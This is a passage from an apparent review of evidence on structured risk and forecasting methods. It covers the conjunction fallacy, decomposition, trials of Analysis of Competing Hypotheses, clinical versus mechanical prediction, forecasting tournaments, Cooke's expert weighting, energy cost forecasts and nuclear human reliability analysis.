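Their experiments with students suggest that adding a cause or motive makes a story more coherent, and that readers take the coherence as a sign of likelihood. In April 1982 they asked 245 undergraduates about the coming year. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2 percent. Others estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1 percent. In another problem, students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude by probability. On average, they ranked "Mr. P. killed one of his employees" as less probable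 than the same statement with the words "to prevent him from talking to the police" added. This matters particularly for security assessments, which often describe an attacker with a purpose and a plan.

Tversky and Kahneman give a second reason to distrust scenarios as a source of probabilities. A story suits an outcome that needs several likely steps in a row, such as the success of a plan, but not an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Accidents in complex systems are often of the second kind. A single narrative can follow only one route to an accident, while an OR gate in a fault tree adds up the probabilities of all the routes on the diagram.

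These errors shrink when people have to consider the parts. Researchers asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second question. The researchers then varied the wording for new groups.

| How the researchers asked | Share who broke the rule |
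|---|---|
| Two percentages | 65% |
| Also asked first for the percentage of men over 55 | 31% |
| Asked for numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers, and also the number of men over 55 | 11% |

Asking for the number of men over 55 is a small decomposition, and it halved the errors with little extra effort. Asking for counts of people instead of percentages reduced errors even more. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The table partly supports him, since the error became rare but did not vanish. The frequency format also fits a survey of 100 men more naturally than a diplomatic crisis, which will happen once or not at all. And Tversky and Kahneman say they chose their problems to provoke errors, so the 65 percent figure is not an estimate of how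 often a working analyst would make the same mistake.

### Estimating a quantity in parts

The experiments on estimation measured accuracy directly. Before running their own study of ten quantities, MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies that asked people to estimate figures such as the number of packs of Polaroid film used in the United States in a year. They separated the very large and uncertain quantities from the rest, and compared direct estimates with estimates made by breaking a quantity into parts and multiplying them. The table gives the typical error as a factor.

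| Quantities | Number of problems | Direct estimate | Built from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large and uncertain, 1988 study | 6 | 99.3 | 3.0 |
| Very large and uncertain, 1975 study | 3 | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| Smaller and more certain, 1988 study | 5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Not very large, 1975 study | 1 | 5.4 | 2.3 |

Decomposition greatly improves accuracy where direct estimates are very poor, but slightly reduces it for quantities that people can already judge to within a factor of two, such as the number of physicians or marriages. MacGregor and Armstrong sorted these problems after the results were published, which makes it easier to find a pattern. Their later experiment was a fairer test because it used new people and new problems, and it found much the same pattern.

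One anecdote illustrates how badly people judge very large numbers. The 1975 paper misprinted one of its answers as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. The authors missed the error in the proofs, and later papers repeated the number without anyone questioning it.

MacGregor and Armstrong advise breaking up a problem only when it is highly uncertain. One of their gauges of uncertainty, which an assessor can check in advance, is how widely people's direct estimates vary. In their data, this gauge worked when the spread was extreme. On four of the ten quantities, the upper quartile of the direct estimates was at least 100 times the lower. Estimating from parts reduced the error on all four, although on two of them the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

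Spread was a misleading gauge for the quantities on which direct estimates varied less. Direct estimates of the yearly number of US car accidents had quartiles only about 15-fold apart, less than for six of the other nine problems. Yet nearly all of them were too low, and three-quarters were about 1.5 million or fewer, when the true number was 24.1 million. The estimates built from parts were more scattered, with quartiles about 50-fold apart, but they were centred near the truth. For bank failures, the direct estimates were more spread out than for car accidents, and using parts roughly doubled the error, though this difference could also be chance. Experts who agree on a direct estimate of a risk may therefore share a mistake, and a more scattered set of answers can be closer to the truth.

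*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor's 2001 review of this research, recommends decomposition for highly uncertain quantities, such as numbers in the millions or more, and for quantities in unfamiliar units. It also warns about errors in the same direction, which are likely when assessors judge every part of a new technology's risk from the same few reports.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

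Intelligence agencies have made the largest real-world use of structured reasoning, mostly without control groups. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken assessments of Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion, reviewers blamed failures of judgment. A 2004 US law then required analysts to use "structured analytic techniques", set procedures meant to counter bias. Mandel and colleagues point out that agencies adopted most of these techniques because they looked sensible, and did little to test them.

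The best-known technique is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed. Its main target is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. The analyst works through eight steps:

1. List all the hypotheses, ideally so that exactly one of them must be true.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Working across each row, rate how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
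4. Refine the matrix by dropping or moving down evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.
6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few pieces of evidence.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses.
8. Name future observations that would confirm or undermine the conclusion.

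ACH is also a structured model, and its rule for combining ratings can rank hypotheses in the wrong order, as a risk matrix can with hazards. Mandel and colleagues give an example with five pieces of evidence, in which hypothesis A is rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 and hypothesis B is rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH adds up only the negative ratings, so it ranks B (−1) as more likely than A (−2), although four of the five pieces of evidence favour A.

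A probability calculation would usually reverse that ranking. Suppose the ratings −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 mean that the evidence had a 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent chance of appearing if the hypothesis were true. If the pieces of evidence are independent, their joint probability is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066, under A, and 0.5³ × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.026, under B. The evidence favours A by about 2.5 to 1.

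Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a scientific law but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but one contrary report seldom refutes a claim about a single case, such as "this country is building a nuclear weapon." The rule also omits base rates, so a far-fetched hypothesis starts with the same weight as a common one.

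Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) add in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that rating the evidence row by row discourages analysts from asking whether the items depend on one another. For example, three reports from the same informant fill three rows as if they were independent. The analyst who left the flood out of the hospital's fault tree similarly overlooked that failures can depend on one another.

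### What the trials of ACH found

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran the most informative trial, reported in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. They randomly divided 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation into two groups of 25. One group took the organisation's half-day course in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and then had to use the technique. The other used whatever approach they liked and took the course afterwards. The analysts were in their late twenties on average and had a little over a year's experience.

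Each analyst had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes, Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo, made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the region's people. The analysts also learned 12 facts about the man, such as whether he used social media, and how common each fact was in each tribe. The researchers could calculate the right answer from these numbers with Bayes' theorem, assuming the facts were independent. The man had a 46 percent chance of being a Conda, 31 percent a Dengo, 15 percent a Bango and 8 percent an Acanda.

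| | ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Noted all 12 facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on particular facts | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Applied their scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

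Analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) considered the evidence more thoroughly than those who didn't, but they were no more likely to be right. Both groups did only slightly better than the 25% expected from random guessing. Some totals in the table are smaller because the researchers couldn't code every answer.

Nearly all the analysts who used ACH ignored the tribes' sizes, as the row on size shows, and this may be why the extra care helped so little. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows how strongly the 12 facts pointed to it. The result is 1.5 for the Conda (46/30) and 1.6 for the Acanda (8/5), so on the facts alone the two tribes fit the man about equally well. They differ mainly in size, with six Conda for every Acanda, so an analyst who ignored size had no good way to choose between them.

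The newly trained analysts didn't follow the method closely either. Only 5 of the 25 relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as the scoring rule requires, while 19 counted both consistent and inconsistent evidence. This may not have harmed them, since the rule is flawed, but the trial tested ACH as new trainees use it and provides little evidence about what an expert user might achieve.

The trial was too small to rule out a real effect in either direction. The difference in correct answers was under 3 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from about 24 points in favour of the control group to 29 points in favour of ACH. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 35 to 50 percent correct, the trial would have needed around 170 analysts per group.

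Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave to each tribe, which carry more information than a single choice. Analysts who had used ACH were marginally less accurate. Their probabilities were also less coherent, meaning that they more often broke laws of probability, such as the rule that the chances of the four tribes must add up to 1.

Earlier trials also provide little support for ACH. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 study of 24 people in which Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in those without analytic experience but not in those with it, partly because the experienced people showed less bias to begin with. Convertino and colleagues studied nine groups of three students but had no comparison, because every group used a version of ACH. Kretz and colleagues gave 27 junior engineers one of several techniques, and ACH did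 not consistently outperform the others. In 2019 Whitesmith found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence.

The tribe experiment assumed that every fact was accurate, which intelligence analysts can rarely do. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, instead gave participants evidence from sources of varying reliability. ACH still did not make the participants' probabilities more coherent.

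### Correcting the answers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues adjusted the analysts' answers after the analysts had finished, and this helped far more than the technique had. The adjustment relies on the rule that the four probabilities must add up to 1 and needs no new information about the tribes.

Suppose an analyst gives the Acanda 0.2, the Bango 0.3, the Conda 0.5 and the Dengo 0.4. These add up to 1.4. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives the nearest set that adds up to 1, which is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3.

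| Tribe | Correct | Analyst | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bango | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Conda | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Dengo | 0.31 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The average error falls from 0.10 to 0.035. The figure for the Conda gets slightly worse, but the other three improve by more. Averaging several analysts' corrected answers reduces the error further, because their errors partly cancel. In the actual experiment, the two steps together cut the average error by more than half.

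Requiring analysts to follow a procedure while they thought did not improve their accuracy, but applying a simple rule to their numbers afterwards improved it a lot. Advocates of structure often conflate these two effects. The rule works equally well on the answers of analysts who used no technique, so an organisation could let its experts reason as they prefer, as long as they give probabilities at the end for a statistician to apply the rule to.

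Forcing the probabilities to add up to 1 was guaranteed to bring them nearer to a possible answer only because the man certainly belonged to one of the four tribes. There is no such guarantee when a list of the ways a new technology could fail is incomplete. Making the probabilities of the listed failures add up to 1 would then spread the chance of the missing failures over them, as readers of the short fault tree did unprompted.

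### Whether the techniques should be judged on accuracy

Supporters of ACH can reply that these trials measured the wrong thing. According to Mandel and colleagues, the US government describes its main purpose as making an analyst's hypotheses and evidence explicit. A colleague who sees the matrix can challenge a rating or ask about a missing hypothesis, which is hard to do with a finished essay. Dhami and colleagues note that no such technique can guarantee accuracy, since the result depends on the skill of the person using it.

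The 2019 trial gives this defence some support. Analysts who used ACH were far more likely to write down all the evidence and check which parts of it mattered, and a supervisor would value both. However, a record of reasoning is useful only if it is accurate. Only 1 of the 25 analysts who used ACH applied the scoring rule consistently across the matrix, and few drew their conclusion by the rule they had been taught, so a reviewer who relied on the matrix to see how an analyst reached a conclusion would often have been misled.

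The government's manual also claims more than the defence does. Mandel and colleagues quote its statement that ACH has proved "highly effective" with large amounts of data. The manual cites no evidence for this, and agencies that make such claims about results have to accept having them tested. The techniques may also do harm. Chang and Tetlock have warned that countering one bias may push analysts into the opposite one, for example from overconfidence into underconfidence.

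For a risk assessor, the value of exposed reasoning depends on whether somebody examines it. No trial described here had a second person review the analyst's matrix and then measured whether the final judgment improved. An experiment that tested this defence directly would need four groups (matrix and narrative, each with and without review), because a reviewer can also examine a written narrative.

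### From short tasks to new technologies

All these experiments gave participants a problem that was already defined. In the tribe task, the scenario named the four hypotheses, and 48 of the 50 analysts listed all of them. The researchers also supplied the base rates and the probability of every fact, so a short computer program could have solved the problem. People who assess a new technology have none of this information. Their hardest task is often to think of the hypotheses, and ACH might help with that in ways these trials could not detect, but there is no evidence yet that it does.

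The experiments also allowed much less time than a full engineering study. The analysts had half a day's training, and the students in the estimation experiments had never built a model before. A team that spends months on a fault tree can look for missing branches, check its data and bring in outsiders. Poor results from people new to a tool are therefore weak evidence against a full engineering study. They are better evidence about checklists, matrices and workshops, which organisations often use after similarly brief training.

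The result on detailed scenarios probably carries over better. The forecasters in Istanbul were professionals, and each of them saw only one version of a question. Ministers and company boards usually meet a risk in the same way, as a single written account with no plainer version alongside it. Tversky and Kahneman think that tests in which each person sees one version may give the more realistic view of everyday reasoning, because people seldom get to compare a story with its outline in real life. Asking readers how likely the outcome is on its own before showing them the scenario would be an easy safeguard, similar to the extra question about men over 55.

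The pruned-tree result is the most worrying one for new technologies because it occurred under such favourable conditions. Mechanics routinely deal with cars that won't start, and the causes are well known, yet they still gave too little weight to the causes that the researchers had removed from the tree. People who assess a technology with only a few years of use have seen few of its failures, and their fault tree may omit causes that nobody has identified.

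## Scored forecasts by formulas, experts and groups

The experiments on fault trees and intelligence techniques used problems that researchers had written. Other researchers have collected real predictions and scored them once the outcomes were known. These predictions cover psychiatric patients, elections, wars and the price of solar panels.

### Formulas against clinicians

The oldest of these comparisons comes from psychology, where Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in 1954. The studies compared how well simple statistical formulas and human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, predicted outcomes such as academic success or violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only some of the information that the clinicians had.

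Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, compared two ways of making predictions across 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction applies a fixed rule to the data, such as a weighted sum of test scores, while in clinical prediction a person weighs the data in their head. The mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two did about equally well. Mechanical prediction kept its advantage regardless of the task or the clinicians' experience.

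Clinicians did relatively worse when they also had an interview to go on. Kahneman had met the same problem in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and a personal interview. He felt sure of his assessments, but results from the training school showed that they had almost no predictive value.

Kuncel and colleagues (2013) conclude from earlier reviews that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. This supports letting experts judge the parts and a rule combine them, as a structured risk model does.

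A 1970 study by Goldberg suggests one reason the rule helps. In it, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted an equation that reproduced how that person weighted the 11 test scales. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The equations contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but unlike people, who are often inconsistent, they always gave identical cases the same diagnosis.

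Goldberg's method is attractive for a new technology because the equation can be fitted to cases the expert has judged, without a record of accidents. But the equation also copies the expert's mistakes, so if an engineer ignores floods, the equation will leave them out too. In most comparisons of formulas with experts, statisticians had fitted the formulas' weights to past cases with known outcomes. An analyst who builds a fault tree for a new machine has few such cases, so the success of formulas with patients is only indirect evidence for fault trees.

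### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed, while Klein spent much of his studying professionals whose intuition worked. They expected their joint article to set out their disagreements but found they agreed on most issues.

Klein's best-known subjects were commanders of firefighting crews, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it mentally and carried it out if it seemed to work. Other researchers studied nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could spot dangerous infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how.

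Kahneman and Klein argue that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and they have had enough practice to learn them. Share prices are not regular enough for traders to develop it, because any public information that predicted a price would already be in the price. Long-term political forecasters face the same problem. Philip Tetlock followed experts' predictions over many years and found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

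People can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. One doctor in the early twentieth century often had a hunch that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the two conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein say that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, the same quality that made detailed scenarios persuasive to the forecasters in Istanbul. They recommend looking instead at the environment and at the expert's history of learning in it.

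A new technology partly meets the condition of regularity. Its metal parts corrode and crack much as those in older machines do, so reliable cues exist. The cues are weaker where the danger comes from attackers who adapt, or from uses nobody has tried. A new technology largely fails the condition of practice, because no one has seen many serious accidents with a machine that has been in service for only two years. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Years of fighting ordinary fires have not taught them how such a building will behave.

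The same person's expertise can be sound for one task and unsound for another. Auditors, for example, can be reliable on accounts receivable and much less reliable on signs of fraud. Similarly, a rocket engineer may be good at judging whether a weld will hold but bad at judging how likely the whole vehicle is to be lost. This is a reason to ask experts about the parts they know.

Expert narrative still has a use. Klein considers the ability to recognise an abnormal situation a mark of real expertise. An engineer who writes that a crack is unlike any they have seen has told the reader something important, even if they can't attach a probability to it.

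### Whether precise numbers carry information

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) uses the story as an example of the harm vague language can do. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the context, so a forecast worded that way is very hard to prove wrong.

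Friedman and colleagues tested the claim, common among analysts who defend vague words for probability, that world politics is too complex for more precise estimates and that the difference between 60 and 70 percent is only gut feeling. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

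The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category and scored it again. If the finer detail were noise, rounding would not worsen the scores, and it might even improve them by moderating overconfident forecasts. If someone gives an event a 0.95 chance and it happens, the squared error is 0.0025. With three equal categories, the forecast becomes 0.83 and the error 0.028. With two, the forecast becomes 0.75 and the error 0.0625.

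The two-category version corresponds to phrases such as "we assess", which indicate only that a claim is probably true. The three-category version corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence. The seven unequal categories are the probability ranges that US intelligence guidelines have assigned to terms such as "likely" since 2015. The table gives the median increase in the Brier score across the questions, so a higher figure means a greater loss of accuracy.

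| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The finer numbers carried information even for the weakest group. But most forecasters lost less than 1 percent when they had seven categories with agreed ranges, so the results are much stronger evidence against undefined words than against a well-defined verbal scale.

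The superforecasters were the top 2 percent of performers each year. Rounding increased their error by such large percentages partly because their error was so low before rounding, with a median Brier score of 0.032. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.98 to an event that happens, rounding it to 0.75 raises the squared error from 0.0004 to 0.0625, which is a small absolute increase but multiplies the error by about 156.

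Rounding had mixed effects at the ends of the scale, where the forecasts most resemble estimates of rare accidents. When ordinary forecasters gave a probability below about 14 percent, rounding it to 7 percent made scores 3.4 percent worse on average but 0.5 percent better at the median. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, the median improved by 7.5 percent. Many forecasters therefore drew distinctions near zero that they could not support, but rounding superforecasters' most extreme forecasts still made them less accurate. Nineteen percent of all forecasts were exactly 0 or 100 percent.

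Friedman and colleagues also found that forecasters who had brief training, worked in teams or had answered more questions tended to be better at using fine distinctions between probabilities. Education, numeracy and cognitive style made almost no difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill. An agency could therefore expect many of its analysts to learn to use probabilities, including those who dislike numbers.

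The study had limits. All the forecasters gave numbers, so the researchers simulated the verbal forecasts. They argue that an analyst who follows the official guidelines already has to place a judgment on a numerical scale before choosing a word. Forecasters also made their predictions, on average, only 76 days before the questions closed.

The test compared precise numbers with coarse ones, not formal breakdowns with direct estimates. Participants could reason as they liked, and superforecasters typically drew on many kinds of information without using any single framework. The evidence supports attaching numbers to expert judgments, whether or not the expert builds a model first.

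### Training and teams

The Good Judgment Project also ran randomised experiments, and *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports those from the first two years. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each training lesson took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and keep their probabilities consistent. Probability training taught them to look for base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Separately, the researchers assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to discuss the questions in online teams of up to 25.

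The scores below are from the first year and cover questions that stayed open for at least a month. They use Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, on which a person who answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Working arrangement and lesson | Forecasts in the first week | Forecasts in the last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no lesson | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.29 |
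| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Team, no lesson | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Team, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Over the whole first year, probability training improved accuracy more than scenario training, and scenario training improved it more than no training. Scenario training was closer to a structured method, so the results suggest that a little structure helps and that base rates help more. This was a weak test of structure, because the scenario lesson recommended decision trees but did not require forecasters to draw them. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent over four years of tournaments.

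Teams gained most in the last week, after members had time to share news and question each other's reasons. Members who commented more also tended to be more accurate. Defenders of structured techniques argue that these techniques expose reasoning to colleagues. The team results give that argument some support, although members here were reading ordinary comments rather than structured analyses.

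In the second year the researchers put 60 of the best forecasters into separate teams. These superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last, compared with 0.46 and 0.26 for untrained people working alone. Their lead did not shrink in the second year, as it would have if they had only been lucky. But because they were selected for skill and also grouped together, the experiment can't separate the effect of their own talent from that of talented teammates.

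Untrained people working alone scored 0.44 in the first week, only a little better than the 0.5 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Much of the accuracy came from forecasting close to the event. Someone who must decide whether to license a new technology has to judge early, often years before the outcome.

### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

Most tests require experts to state probabilities, which may disadvantage those who normally write prose. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, avoided this by taking 99 forecasts from 41 finished intelligence reports. They posted the same questions on a prediction market that the US intelligence community ran on a classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability.

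To score the reports, the researchers asked experienced analysts who had not used the market to infer the probability that each passage implied. The researchers concluded that the market was more accurate.

Mandel's reply, *Too soon to tell* (2019), argues that those inferred numbers may partly reflect the readers' opinions instead of the authors'. Only five analysts did the reading, and each made a personal forecast on a question before inferring what the report meant. Their inferences correlated strongly with their own forecasts. Mandel also found that the five readers' individual probability forecasts were as accurate as the market's. If so, the result is weak evidence that a crowd beats an expert.

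The study does show that accuracy is hard to judge when forecasts leave out numbers. The report writers never recorded the probabilities they had in mind, so neither side of the dispute can say how accurate they were, or whether the fault lies with the writers, their wording or the readers. Friedman and colleagues cite a large study by Mandel and Barnes, which found the forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports surprisingly well calibrated. Expert reports can therefore contain good forecasts, and an agency that records its analysts' probabilities can measure how good they are.

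Markets have a longer public record. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports an average gap of less than one percentage point between predicted and observed frequencies over 1,141 resolved questions. Servan-Schreiber is reporting on his own company's market, and the figure measures calibration, which does not by itself make a market better than a good analyst.

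### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

When experts disagree, an assessor can average their answers equally or give more weight to those with a better record. Such records are hard to find because people turn to experts where other data do not exist, as Colson and Cooke (2018) point out in *Expert Elicitation*. Roger Cooke's Classical Model therefore adds test questions from the experts' own field whose answers the assessor knows or will soon learn. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the method as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis, which the test questions can support or undermine.

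For each question, an expert typically gives a median and a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. Over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value outside the range, and the rest should fall about equally above and below the medians.

| | Below the range | In the range, below the median | In the range, above the median | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
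| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Engineer A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Engineer B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from the expected pattern by chance. The usual approximation gives 0.83 for A and 0.014 for B. The method also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Suppose B scores 2 and A scores 1. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, which is 0.83 for A and 0.028 for B. A therefore receives about 97 percent of the weight, despite B's higher informativeness, because B's ranges missed half the true values.

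The assessor then asks A and B how likely a seal in a new machine is to leak within a year. A says 10 percent and B says 1 percent. Equal weights give a combined estimate of 5.5 percent, and Cooke's weights give 9.7 percent.

The test questions have proved necessary, because across 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), they report that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. People have used the method to study volcanic eruptions, aviation safety and public health, among other subjects.

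That comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours Cooke's method. Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. Researchers responded with cross-validation, which Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* describes as setting the weights on some of the test questions and scoring them on the others. When Colson and Cooke used 80 percent of the questions to set the weights, the performance-weighted answers had a better combined score than the equally weighted answers in 26 of the 33 studies. Their statistical accuracy was lower, but their much narrower ranges more than made up for it. An assessor of catastrophic risk might not want that trade, since a range that is too narrow gives false precision.

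A few answers can also change an expert's score substantially. If one more of engineer A's ten true values had landed above the range instead of just inside it, A's accuracy score would have dropped from 0.83 to about 0.31. The studies used between 5 and 55 test questions each. Cross-validation tests experts only on more test questions, and assessors seldom learn the true answer to the question they cared about. They therefore usually have to assume that an engineer's record on old seals carries over to a new machine.

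### Experts and trend models on energy costs

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) provides a rare test on technologies that were still developing. It compares the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from various past years, some made by expert elicitation and the others by simple formulas.

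The formulas extend a past trend. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If a device costs $100 and its cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling, three doublings bring it to about $51. Moore's law assumes a fixed percentage fall each year, so a forecast needs only the date. Neither formula breaks the technology into components, and both are closer to a base rate than to a fault tree.

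The formulas' ranges contained the 2019 cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the formulas' medians were closer to it. In the researchers' forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report the same weakness in earlier reviews, where true values too often fell outside experts' ranges.

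Social pressure may explain some of this, since it affects experts but not formulas. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, the researcher Gambhir says that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80 percent fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has already fallen that fast.

Both methods still underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because policies and markets changed the energy sector. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* explains that trend models implicitly treat the past rate of change as the best guide to the future. When something disrupts the trend, a formula that was more accurate than the experts can still be wrong in the same direction. Gambhir (2021) notes that forecasts can also overestimate progress if materials run short or a technology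 reaches a physical limit.

More elaborate models are not necessarily more accurate either. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that traditional models of the whole energy economy, which contain far more explicit structure than Wright's law, systematically overestimated the costs of renewable technologies and underestimated how fast countries would install them. The simple formulas succeeded because researchers could fit them to long records and check them. CMCC points out that experts are often the only source when a technology is so new that nobody has collected data.

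### What catastrophic risks lack

All these forecasts concerned outcomes that arrived soon and often. Clinicians' predictions covered hundreds of patients at a time. The tournament organisers chose questions that would close within the study and that a judge could settle. A cost forecast can be checked against the actual price every year.

Rare accidents leave too few outcomes to score, even in a large tournament. If each of the 380 questions had concerned a different accident with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, there would have been about a two in three chance that none happened, and anyone who had forecast zero probability for every accident would then have had a perfect score.

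Some philosophers and economists have doubted that a unique event can have a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) present the reply that every event is unique in some way, depending on what it is compared with. The tournaments avoided the problem by scoring each person over many different questions.

For rare accidents, assessors can choose people by their record on ordinary questions, as Cooke's method does, and trust that the skill carries over. Friedman and colleagues' results suggest caution, because ordinary forecasters had the least success with fine distinctions near the ends of the probability scale. Superforecasters did better, but even they showed their skill in whole percentages. A reactor designer may have to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, which both lie between 0 and 1 percent.

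## Engineering risk models tested on simulators and repeated by separate teams

When a pipe bursts in a reactor, the control room operators have to work out what has happened and respond in time, so a PRA needs the probability that they will fail as well as the probability that equipment will. Engineers estimate the operators' part through human reliability analysis (HRA). Its main result is the human error probability, the chance that a crew fails a particular task in a particular accident.

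Researchers can test these probabilities, which are one part of a PRA, by putting real operators in a simulator, starting an accident and seeing whether they cope. They can't test the model's total directly, because that would require causing many real meltdowns. Crews fail hard tasks in the simulator often enough for researchers to count the failures. The result matters for the rest of the model because human error often sits at an AND gate, where an estimate 100 times too low makes the calculated accident frequency 100 times too low as well.

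### Fourteen crews and thirteen teams

In *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports the first major comparison of this kind. Fourteen crews of licensed operators worked in a full-scale simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, from industry, regulators and research institutes, predicted how the crews would perform.

The simulator copied a pressurised water reactor, in which hot water from the reactor runs through tubes in the steam generators and boils a separate supply of water around them. Each crew faced two kinds of accident. In one, a tube burst and let reactor water into the clean water around it. In the other, the pumps that feed the steam generators failed, so the reactor lost its usual way of shedding heat.

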